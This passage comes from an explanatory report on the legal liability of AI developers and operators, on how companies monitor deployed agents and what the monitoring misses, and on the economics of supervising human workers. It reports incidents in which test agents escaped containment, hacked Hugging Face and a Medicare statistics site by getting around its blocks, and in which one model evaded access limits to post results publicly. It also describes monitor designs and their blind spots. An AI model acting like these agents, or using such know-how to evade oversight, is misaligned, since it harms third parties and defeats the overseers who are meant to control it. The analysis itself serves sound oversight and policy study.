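3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties. Huang's dissertation chapter, *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers*, gives almost the opposite version of the second condition, requiring that gatekeepers already have an incentive to act. The wording that Zittrain quotes better explains why a legal duty would be needed, since there is little point in compelling a company to do what it would do anyway.

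The first condition rules out many cases. A fraudulent shop with an address and a bank account, for example, can be sued or fined, so there is less need to hold its suppliers responsible. GTG-1002 easily meets the condition.

**A model developer** has some reason to act, because attacks carried out with its model damage its reputation. But it also earns money from the accounts it would have to close, and outsiders suffer most of the harm. It can't reliably stop a wrongdoer who has a good substitute. Open-weight models currently catch up in about four to seven months, so a developer can be a reliable gatekeeper for a new capability only for that long. Looking for misuse is affordable because the requests already pass through the developer's servers. But it is difficult to tell an attacker from an honest tester, so strict liability would push the developer to refuse both.

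**A cloud provider** collects rent from good and bad customers alike, so the second condition holds. The fourth is harder to meet, because the provider can see how much computing a customer uses and roughly what kind, but not whether an agent is stealing passwords. Requiring it to inspect every customer's work would invade the privacy of them all. It would be a reasonable gatekeeper for simple facts, such as who is renting thousands of chips.

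**A payment firm** comes closest to passing when the misconduct depends on its services. A refund fraud can't pay out if the firm refuses the transfer, and the firm already checks customers and transactions. Governments have long required banks to make such checks. Huang cites an $85 million fine on the bank HSBC for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing. A payment firm is a poor choice for preventing espionage, because data can be stolen without a suspicious payment. A new duty may also be less necessary where the firm already bears losses from fraud.

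The banks' experience also shows how such duties can harm other people. Huang describes how a bank can tighten its checks to send launderers to its rivals, which then tighten theirs, until all of them spend more than the checks are worth to society. Some banks instead drop whole groups of risky customers or leave a region, as several did in the Caribbean. People who already struggled to get an account then find it even harder. A payment firm held responsible for every fraudulent agent might likewise refuse payments from all agents, including the honest shop's.

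A lighter duty is to report suspected wrongdoing. Zittrain, simplifying Kraakman, distinguishes whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence its conduct. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal, modeled on money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers to report clients they suspect to regulators but do nothing more. A cloud provider could make such a report even if its suspicion were unexplained. A mistaken report does less damage than a mistaken ban, though reporting helps only if somebody reads the reports.

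Huang adds that raising penalties for wrongdoers can make gatekeepers who have to block wrongdoing less careful. Suppose a government doubles the fine for fraud but investigates half as many cases. A fraudster's expected fine stays the same, but the authorities catch fewer fraudsters and therefore fewer of the gatekeepers who let them through. Gatekeepers then have less reason to be careful. For gatekeepers who only have to report wrongdoing, Huang finds that the change could either strengthen or weaken this incentive.

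Liability can also discourage a company from monitoring. In 1991 a US court ruled for the online service CompuServe in a defamation case because it believed that the company could not screen what subscribers posted. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy did screen messages. As Zittrain recounts, that court accepted that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the decision in 1996. An AI company that became liable for anything its monitoring detected would have the same reason to monitor less. Tying liability to a required standard of monitoring would avoid this, if someone can define the standard.

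### The operator's duties under Article 26

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the operator directly. Article 26 covers only "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The refund agent is not one of them. If the same shop used AI to rank job applicants, it would have to:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it (Article 14 separately makes developers design for such oversight);
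- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor how the system works, and pass relevant information to the developer;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them, and tell staff and their representatives before using such a system on the workforce;
- cooperate with the authorities.

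The operator must stop using the system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must also inform the developer or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. Suppose the shop's personnel manager notices that the system keeps marking down qualified applicants with foreign names. If she has good reason to suspect discrimination, even without proof, the shop must stop using the ranking and report the problem. After a serious incident, such as a breach of applicants' fundamental rights, the shop must immediately inform first the developer and then the regulator.

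This leaves the first decision about suspending the system to the shop, which has an incentive to keep it running because it would otherwise have to sort the applications by hand. To punish a failure to suspend, a regulator would have to show what the shop knew and when. The most likely evidence is the shop's own logs and emails, or a complaint from an applicant. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two applies. A shop with €2 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €60,000.

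No operator has to follow Article 26 yet. Its duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, they now start on August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

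### Who checks the records?

A regulator with a few dozen staff can't read every operator's logs, so lawmakers have turned to outside auditors. California has two laws on them, AB 1405 and SB 813, and Illinois has one, SB 315. The news organisation CalMatters reported in November 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had speeded up California's laws, which create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them.

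Listing auditors in a registry does not make them independent of the companies they examine. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the next contract or, if the company's permission is needed, access to the system.

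A panel that Newsom appointed proposed two remedies. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent or competent enough. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, so that a company could no longer choose a lenient one. Assignment deals more directly with the pressure that Saurous described. Licensing punishes a lack of independence only after somebody notices it, which is hard because a lenient audit looks much like a rigorous audit that found no problems.

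The panel also wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days the law now allows, and to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Both changes would provide evidence that does not depend on the auditor. So far these are only recommendations, and they cover only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. The refund agent will not cause harm on that scale.

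### When the developer is the operator

The checks described so far depend on a second party that sells access, keeps another copy of the records or complains. That party is often missing when a developer uses its own model internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a system used internally may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the version customers get. The company's terms of use bind its customers, and the company is unlikely to suspend its own access.

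Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and a few definitions expressly include internal use. A court might read the wording differently. The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts research and testing before that point, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test that OpenAI had meant to keep enclosed, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying the exemption.

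Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules on which employees may use an advanced internal system, have a team watch its use, and have a separate board oversee decisions about it. The team and the board would both belong to the company, so the proposal to share information about internal systems with government agencies is important. The agencies could compare that information with the company's own account.

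California has tried to get that information through the courts. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. It relies on two old, general kinds of law: the state's ban on unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the safety or property of many people at once.

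The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, used a flawed enclosure, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Under this argument, the wrong would be the company's decision to run the test in that way, along with its public assurances that it kept such tests under strict control. A court would not need to decide whether software can commit a wrong.

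To win its claim about misleading statements, the state will need to compare what OpenAI said with what its staff knew, and most of that evidence is inside the company. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, since opening one forbidden web page and breaking into a hospital's computer systems could each count once.

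OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. The first claim has some support. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta was also examining Anthropic in September. But a company can still be breaking the law when others have the same problem.

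The state wants the court to order safer testing and impose financial penalties. As of early December 2026, its allegations are still pending in court, and no ruling has been reported. A separate group of suits may test similar law sooner. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight other states each sued OpenAI on October 14. Those states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

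### Operators abroad, private copies and governments

The EU's AI Act also covers operators outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Whether that matters to a foreign operator depends on what it has to lose. The French cement company Lafarge, which Huang uses as an example, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and paid a $780 million penalty. A large company with business in many countries would find it hard to ignore an American prosecutor. A foreign shop with no assets in Europe could ignore a European fine, but it might still need a payment firm that can't ignore European regulators.

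An operator that hosts its own model has the same legal duties as one that uses a model hosted by an AI company. If it substantially modifies a high-risk system, the AI Act also gives it the developer's duties. It controls more of the logs, so it must keep more of them. But no AI company has a second copy of the requests, so if the operator deletes its records, investigators have only the traces left on other people's systems.

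File-sharing software had a similar history. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software. Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of these programs, because newer networks had no central service to shut down. He expected regulators to next ask software developers for programs that could be recalled or altered after users had them. The developer of a published model cannot recall it, so regulators must turn to the operator and the outside services the operator uses.

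Governments also operate AI systems. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine public bodies, but some of its rules are stricter for public authorities than for firms. For example, police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need approval from a court or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once. This can work because the court is independent of the police. No comparable authority has power over a foreign intelligence service. A supplier that discovers one among its customers can close the accounts and warn the victims, as Anthropic did, but it cannot hold the service accountable for what it took.

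## How monitoring of deployed AI works and what it misses

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone closes an account, suspends a system or files a lawsuit. A company that handles millions of AI sessions a day can't have people read them all, so software does most of the monitoring, and people see only what it flags.

### From record to action

Monitoring usually runs in five steps. Suppose the shop wants to catch customers who falsely claim that a parcel never came.

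1. **Record.** The program saves the customer's messages, the model's text, each tool call and its result, the time and the account.
2. **Screen.** A classifier, here a small and cheap model that sorts text into categories, scores every session for how much it resembles fraud. Sessions above a chosen threshold go to the next step, and the rest go into storage.
3. **Review by a stronger model.** A larger model reads each flagged session together with the customer's earlier ones. It clears the session or produces a short note on what looks wrong.
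4. **Review by people.** An employee reads the note and looks for facts that neither model had, for example by phoning the courier.
5. **Action.** The shop refuses the refund, closes the account or changes its rules.

An error at one step affects the later steps. If the program saves only the amounts, the classifier has no messages to score. If a fraudulent session scores just below the threshold, no employee will see it. The shop can lower the threshold to catch more fraud, but it will then also flag more honest customers.

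Hugging Face had a system of this kind in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a language model that sorts through security telemetry, the technical records that servers produce, to separate real signals from noise. Several related signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

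What a monitor catches also depends on how much evidence it examines at once. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the pattern across many requests revealed more than any single request. Agents that work alone for hours raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, meaning all of an agent's actions in a session.

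*How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor frontier agent*, yuqianfu's personal summary of both companies' public work, describes how Anthropic's published tools sort many long trajectories into clusters, then name and summarise each cluster for automated evaluation and human review. A reviewer can take in thousands of similar sessions this way, but can easily overlook one odd session inside a large cluster.

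### Checks before an action and after it

The shop can check a refund before the program sends it or after the money has gone. An early check keeps the money safe, but every honest customer has to wait, and a false alarm denies someone a refund they were owed. A later check delays nobody and can use new evidence, such as a delivery photo the courier uploads that evening, but the shop has to get its money back if the refund was wrong.

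Some actions cannot be reversed the way a payment can. OpenAI had told an internal model to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, an office chat service. After about an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

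In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that an agent's action should be checked beforehand if it makes a serious change that is hard to reverse, if uncertainty is high, or if it affects people other than the one who gave the instruction. A step that only reads information may need no check. Under this rule, the shop would let the agent look up orders freely but hold large refunds for a check.

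Public documents describe how companies record agents' actions more often than they describe where someone could stop an agent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical guides and similar documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and only 2 how to recover from a mistake. The sample is not representative because they chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls that they don't describe in public.

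### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they run

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 work before the main model answers, diverting requests on sensitive subjects to a weaker model. Diverting a request by mistake does less harm than refusing it, because a chemistry student whose homework sets off the classifier still gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore flag more requests.

Such a screen needs repair whenever someone finds a gap in it. The US government suspended access to the model in June, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Perez reports that Anthropic disputed the decision, calling the bypass narrow and already known. The company still trained a classifier to block it before the model returned worldwide.

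OpenAI runs checks at several points. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says its customer products have systems to stop dangerous hacking tasks before they reach a model. Codex, its programming agent, also has an "auto-review" mode. Before a tool call that needs elevated permissions runs, a second model examines it and either blocks it or asks the user, while routine calls run without waiting for this review.

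The trajectory monitor works during a session. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built it after suspending internal use of a long-running model because of unwanted behaviour. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

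That judgment deserves some caution. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The replays also did not reproduce the original sessions exactly. OpenAI's post does not give the share of bad actions caught or the number of false alarms, but it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since tuned it to interrupt less.

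For its own research, OpenAI is expanding a system that monitors a model's tool use and its chain of thought, the notes the model writes while working toward an answer. OpenAI aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. It says alerts should reach security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious ones page someone at any hour. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that a page was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

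The report does not show how often OpenAI meets these targets. In August the company was still working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. All such monitoring is also limited because AI systems may behave differently when someone is watching or leave reasoning that is harder to read.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Because harmful sessions are rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag far more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Suppose an AI company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

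- It catches 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and misses 10.
- It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 sessions, which is about 10,000.
- Reviewers therefore receive about 10,090 alerts, of which 90 are real.

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing each day's alerts would take about 840 hours, or 105 people reading for eight hours each.

In general, if a share *p* of sessions is harmful, and the screen catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are real is

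*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the false alarms in the second term far outnumber the real cases in the first, so a better catch rate barely helps the reviewers. If the screen caught all 100 harmful sessions, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 0.9% to about 1%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise that share to 1.8% and halve the reviewers' work.

The company could instead add a stronger model between the classifier and the reviewers. Suppose this model passes on 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company also makes the classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of harmful sessions but flags 1% of harmless ones.

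| Per day | Screen only | Screen and second model | More sensitive screen and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that reach people | 90 | 81 | 89 |
| False alerts that reach people | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 29% | 4% |
| Hours of human review | 840 | 23 | 174 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 19 | 11 |

The second model cuts human work by 97% but nearly doubles the number of missed cases, because it wrongly clears 9 of the 90 that the classifier had caught. With the more sensitive screen, the company recovers most of those and still needs only about a fifth of the original review time. These figures leave out the cost of running the second model and any mistakes by the human reviewers.

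The 2% may also be too low. The honest sessions that set off the first screen look most like harmful ones, so a second model could easily misjudge many of them too. If it flagged 20% of them, reviewers would be back to about 2,080 alerts and 173 hours of review a day.

Hugging Face had this kind of false alarm while investigating the July attack. It first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish between an intruder and a company cleaning up after a break-in. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

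In the example above, a classifier that blocked every flagged session without review would turn away 10,000 honest users a day, or one in a thousand. Some of them would need help urgently, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

### Reading everything or reading a sample

A cheap classifier can score every session. People can read only some of them, so a company has to choose which.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. If the company's staff read 1% of the 10 million sessions, they would spend more than 8,000 hours reading 100,000 sessions and find one harmful session on average. Sampling works much better for common faults. If the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a random sample of 500 refunds will contain about ten mistakes, enough for the shop to see that something needs fixing.

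Reviewing a random sample of sessions can also detect repeated misuse. If one account runs 200 harmful sessions and reviewers read a random 1% of all sessions, they have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of reading at least one of the harmful ones. They still have to recognise it as harmful, which is difficult if each session looks innocent by itself.

When harm is this rare, a reviewer would need an enormous sample of unflagged sessions to learn what the classifier misses. If she read 10,000 of them and found nothing wrong, a standard statistical rule would let her be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are harmful. Across 10 million sessions a day, that would allow for about 3,000 harmful ones, when the classifier in the example misses only 10.

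So the company could not tell from ordinary traffic that its screen catches 90% of harmful sessions. It would have to plant test cases and count how many the screen flags, and the result would apply only to harm that resembles the tests. OpenAI is doing something similar for its research systems by adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

A company can also screen all of one kind of work and very little of another. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought focused on its staff's use of programming agents. It covered research work, such as tests of new models, much less, and the attack on Hugging Face began in one of those tests.

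### How long it took to notice the Hugging Face intrusion

Detection lag is the time between the first harmful act and the moment someone who can respond recognises it as harmful. An alert that staff dismiss does not end the lag. The victim and the AI system's operator can have very different lags for the same event.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested, and no customer was using them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The case is therefore evidence about how a developer monitors its own research, but it offers little evidence about how well OpenAI monitors the products it sells.

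The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover was at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If Hugging Face noticed the intrusion at about the time the activity ended, it did so roughly two and a half days after the agents first obtained the data. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

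OpenAI took about nine days to notice the attack. On July 19, its security software raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, but nothing at first connected this to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that they no longer worked, because Hugging Face had already replaced them during its own response.

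OpenAI also had earlier warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how significant the message board was |
| June 27 | Security software detected a scan of the internal network, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
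| July 5 | A software service had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Security software detected unusual requests linked to a hacking test | Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later |

In the first three cases, OpenAI detected something but did not understand how serious it was, so more sensitive software would not have solved the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

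The account of what staff saw in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13.

The measured lag also depends on which act counts as the first harmful one. The lag to July 20 is nine days from the intrusion at Hugging Face, 12 days from July 8, when the agents again reached the open internet, and 55 days from May 26, when they first reached it through the same kind of service. The 55-day figure is the most useful for judging OpenAI's monitoring, because a response in May might have prevented everything that followed. The nine-day figure better describes how long Hugging Face took to learn whose agents had attacked it.

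The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own storage, and at 15:59 they took full control of one of the machines running their software. Under its new 30-minute rule, OpenAI would expect staff to have paused the tests long before either event, if the alert had been serious enough to page them.

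OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents openly discussed what they were doing, but the company reached this conclusion after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. Its responders had also received an alert in June and let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause a test unless they can rule out a real problem may therefore be a more important change than the monitor.

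### How long it took to notice the Medicare breach

An Australian case from a few weeks earlier had a much longer lag. On June 19, at around 4 or 5 a.m. eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. Like the July intrusion, the case did not involve a released product.

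The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. The defence minister said the site held totals on national healthcare use and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Government systems detected none of this, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

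The delay had several parts:

| Stage | Date (eastern Australia) | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the site | June 19 | |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | September 10 | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff first see the email | September 11 | About 36 hours |
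| Agency confirms the weakness in its site | September 15 | 4 days |

OpenAI found the breach late, in a retrospective review that covered billions of test and training runs. The review was possible only because the company had kept records. Stored records let a company search old sessions for a kind of harm that nobody was looking for at the time.

The agency never detected the breach itself, so its detection lag can't be measured. It learned of the breach 84 days later from OpenAI, whose agent had caused it. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the late notice. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and that delay is hard to attribute to a monitoring failure because OpenAI already knew what had happened and only had to tell the agency.

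It told the agency by emailing an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI contacted the victim the same day it found the evidence.

The long delay also put the agency at risk from other intruders. The agent had entered the site without an account or password, through a weakness in a public page. Services Australia did not know about the weakness for 12 weeks, so it could not set out to fix it, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it too.

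## What it costs to monitor human workers

Whether monitoring an AI system is expensive depends on the alternative, which is often to employ and monitor a person. Economists began studying the cost of monitoring workers long before AI agents existed.

### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, start from any arrangement in which a principal engages an agent to do a job that involves making decisions. "Agent" here means a person, such as a company director or a refund clerk. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would like. Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting "agency cost" into three parts:

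- Monitoring is what the principal spends on limiting the agent's unwanted behaviour.
- Bonding is what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour. For example, a clerk might leave a deposit that the shop keeps if money goes missing.
- Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

They count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, so a $100 limit on refunds would qualify even though nobody observes anything. They define residual loss to include only losses from conflicting interests. A shop also loses money through its clerks' honest mistakes, which a practical calculation should include.

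The shop should aim for the lowest total cost, which usually means accepting some loss. Suppose a human clerk handles 20,000 refunds a year and each check by a reviewer costs $1.50, as in the earlier example. The losses in this table are invented:

| Share of refunds checked | Cost of checks | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 5% | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
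| 20% | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| All | $30,000 | $500 | $30,500 |

Checking 20% instead of 5% would cost another $4,500 and prevent only $1,000 of losses, so the shop is better off checking 5% and accepting the $2,000 loss.

### Why a team needs a monitor

A refund can be traced to one clerk, but much work is harder to attribute to individuals. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. You can't tell how hard each man worked from the weight they load in a day. If ten workers share their output equally and one slacks off, costing the team $100, he loses only $10. Everyone has the same incentive to slack off, so the team produces less than its members would all prefer.

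Alchian and Demsetz propose that one person specialise in monitoring the others. Since the monitor could slack off too, the monitor keeps whatever money remains after paying everyone else, and so bears the loss from doing the job badly. In their account, this makes the monitor the owner of the firm.

Jensen and Meckling agree that monitoring is important but think the emphasis on teams is too narrow. A firm has the same problem with suppliers, customers and lenders, whether or not they produce anything jointly. They add that agency costs arise at every level of management. In a large company, most supervisors are employees who do not keep the profit, so somebody has to supervise them too.

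### Deterrence by sampling

The threat of dismissal can protect work that nobody checks. Let *g* be what a worker gains by shirking or stealing once, *q* the chance that the employer catches her, and *W* what losing the job would cost her. If she considers only the money, the threat deters her when

*qW* ≥ *g*.

If a worker has a 5% chance of being caught and losing her job would cost her $20,000, the expected penalty is $1,000, which deters misconduct that would gain her less than that. The employer can reach 5% by checking one task in 20 and recognising every fault, or by checking one in 10 and recognising half.

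Sampling is therefore more useful here than in the example of 10 million AI sessions, where reading 1% turned up about one harmful session a day. The clerk does not know which refunds the reviewer will pick, so the sample can deter theft across all 20,000. Deterring a $40 theft requires only a 0.2% chance of detection, so the shop can check one refund in 500, which is 40 checks a year and costs $60 in total.

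This works only if the checks are prompt. Suppose the shop examines its sample at the end of the year, after the clerk has stolen $40 a thousand times. The chance that the sample includes at least one theft is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so her expected penalty is about $17,300, less than half of the $40,000 she stole. With immediate checks, the shop would catch her after an average of 500 thefts, when she had stolen $20,000, and her penalty would be the same amount.

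Mistaken accusations weaken the threat, because a worker who may lose her job anyway has less reason to stay honest. If the employer wrongly dismisses honest workers with probability *f*, dishonesty raises the chance of dismissal by only *q* − *f*, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*W* ≥ *g*. A 1% risk of wrongful dismissal lowers the $1,000 in the first example to $800. The threat also has little effect on someone who plans to quit next week, and it can't prevent mistakes a worker doesn't know she is making.

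All of this assumes that the worker would rather not work and has something to lose. That may not be true of an AI agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that designers might build agents that do not shirk.

### Paying more and watching less

Monitoring won't deter a worker from shirking if she could quickly find an equally good job, because she would lose almost nothing by being fired. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explain why an employer might therefore pay more than the market wage, which economists call an efficiency wage. A clerk who earns $5,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, and who expects to stay for four years, has about $20,000 to lose. When many firms do this, wages settle too high for everyone to find work, and the prospect of unemployment becomes the deterrent instead.

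In their model, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

*b* + *e* + (*e*/*d*)(*a* + *s* + *r*).

Here *b* is what an unemployed person receives, *e* is how much the worker values avoiding effort, and *d* is the rate at which the firm catches shirkers. *a* is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, *s* is the rate at which workers lose jobs for reasons other than shirking, and *r* is the interest rate. The last term is the extra pay that makes up for imperfect monitoring. Doubling the detection rate halves this extra pay, and it rises when jobs are easier to find.

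Whether extra pay is cheaper than extra monitoring depends on the cost of each check. Suppose the shop wants to keep deterring gains of up to $1,000 but halves its checks from 5% of refunds to 2.5%. Dismissal must then cost the clerk $40,000 instead of $20,000, so the shop has to pay her another $5,000 a year over four years. At $1.50 a check, making 500 fewer checks a year saves only $750, so the shop should keep checking. If each check took a specialist an hour and cost $30, the saving would be $15,000, and the higher wage would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at $10 a check.

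### What happened when employers watched more closely

The formula for deterrence treats workers as what economists call "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they stand to gain more than they lose. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this idea with an experiment in telephone call centres. The employees asked people for donations, and some reported pledges that nobody had made. The experiment recorded how much employees cheated as the company monitored them more or less closely.

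Many of the employees responded as the formula predicts, but many others did not respond to the changes in monitoring at all. Whether they responded was related to how they felt the employer treated them in general. Extra checks therefore have no effect on some staff, and treating people badly may increase how much checking an employer needs.

#### Theft in restaurants

The largest of these studies, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), covers 392 restaurants in 38 US states. It examined what happened when five restaurant chains installed software that looks for theft in till records. In the most common trick, a customer pays cash for a drink, and the waiter keeps the cash and moves the drink to the bill of a new guest who has ordered the same thing. The software sent managers a weekly report naming suspected thieves. Its makers designed it to avoid accusing honest waiters, which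 meant that it missed many thefts.

The chains installed the theft-monitoring software at different times. According to the vendor, the order depended on its installation team's schedule, not on which restaurants had the most theft. The staggered timing let Pierce and colleagues compare each restaurant's change after installation with changes at other restaurants over the same weeks. The vendor also ran the software over old records, so the researchers could measure suspected theft from before any manager saw a report.

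| Per restaurant per week | Average over the data | Change after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft the software could identify | $108 | −$24 (22%) |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | +$927 (about 10.5%) |
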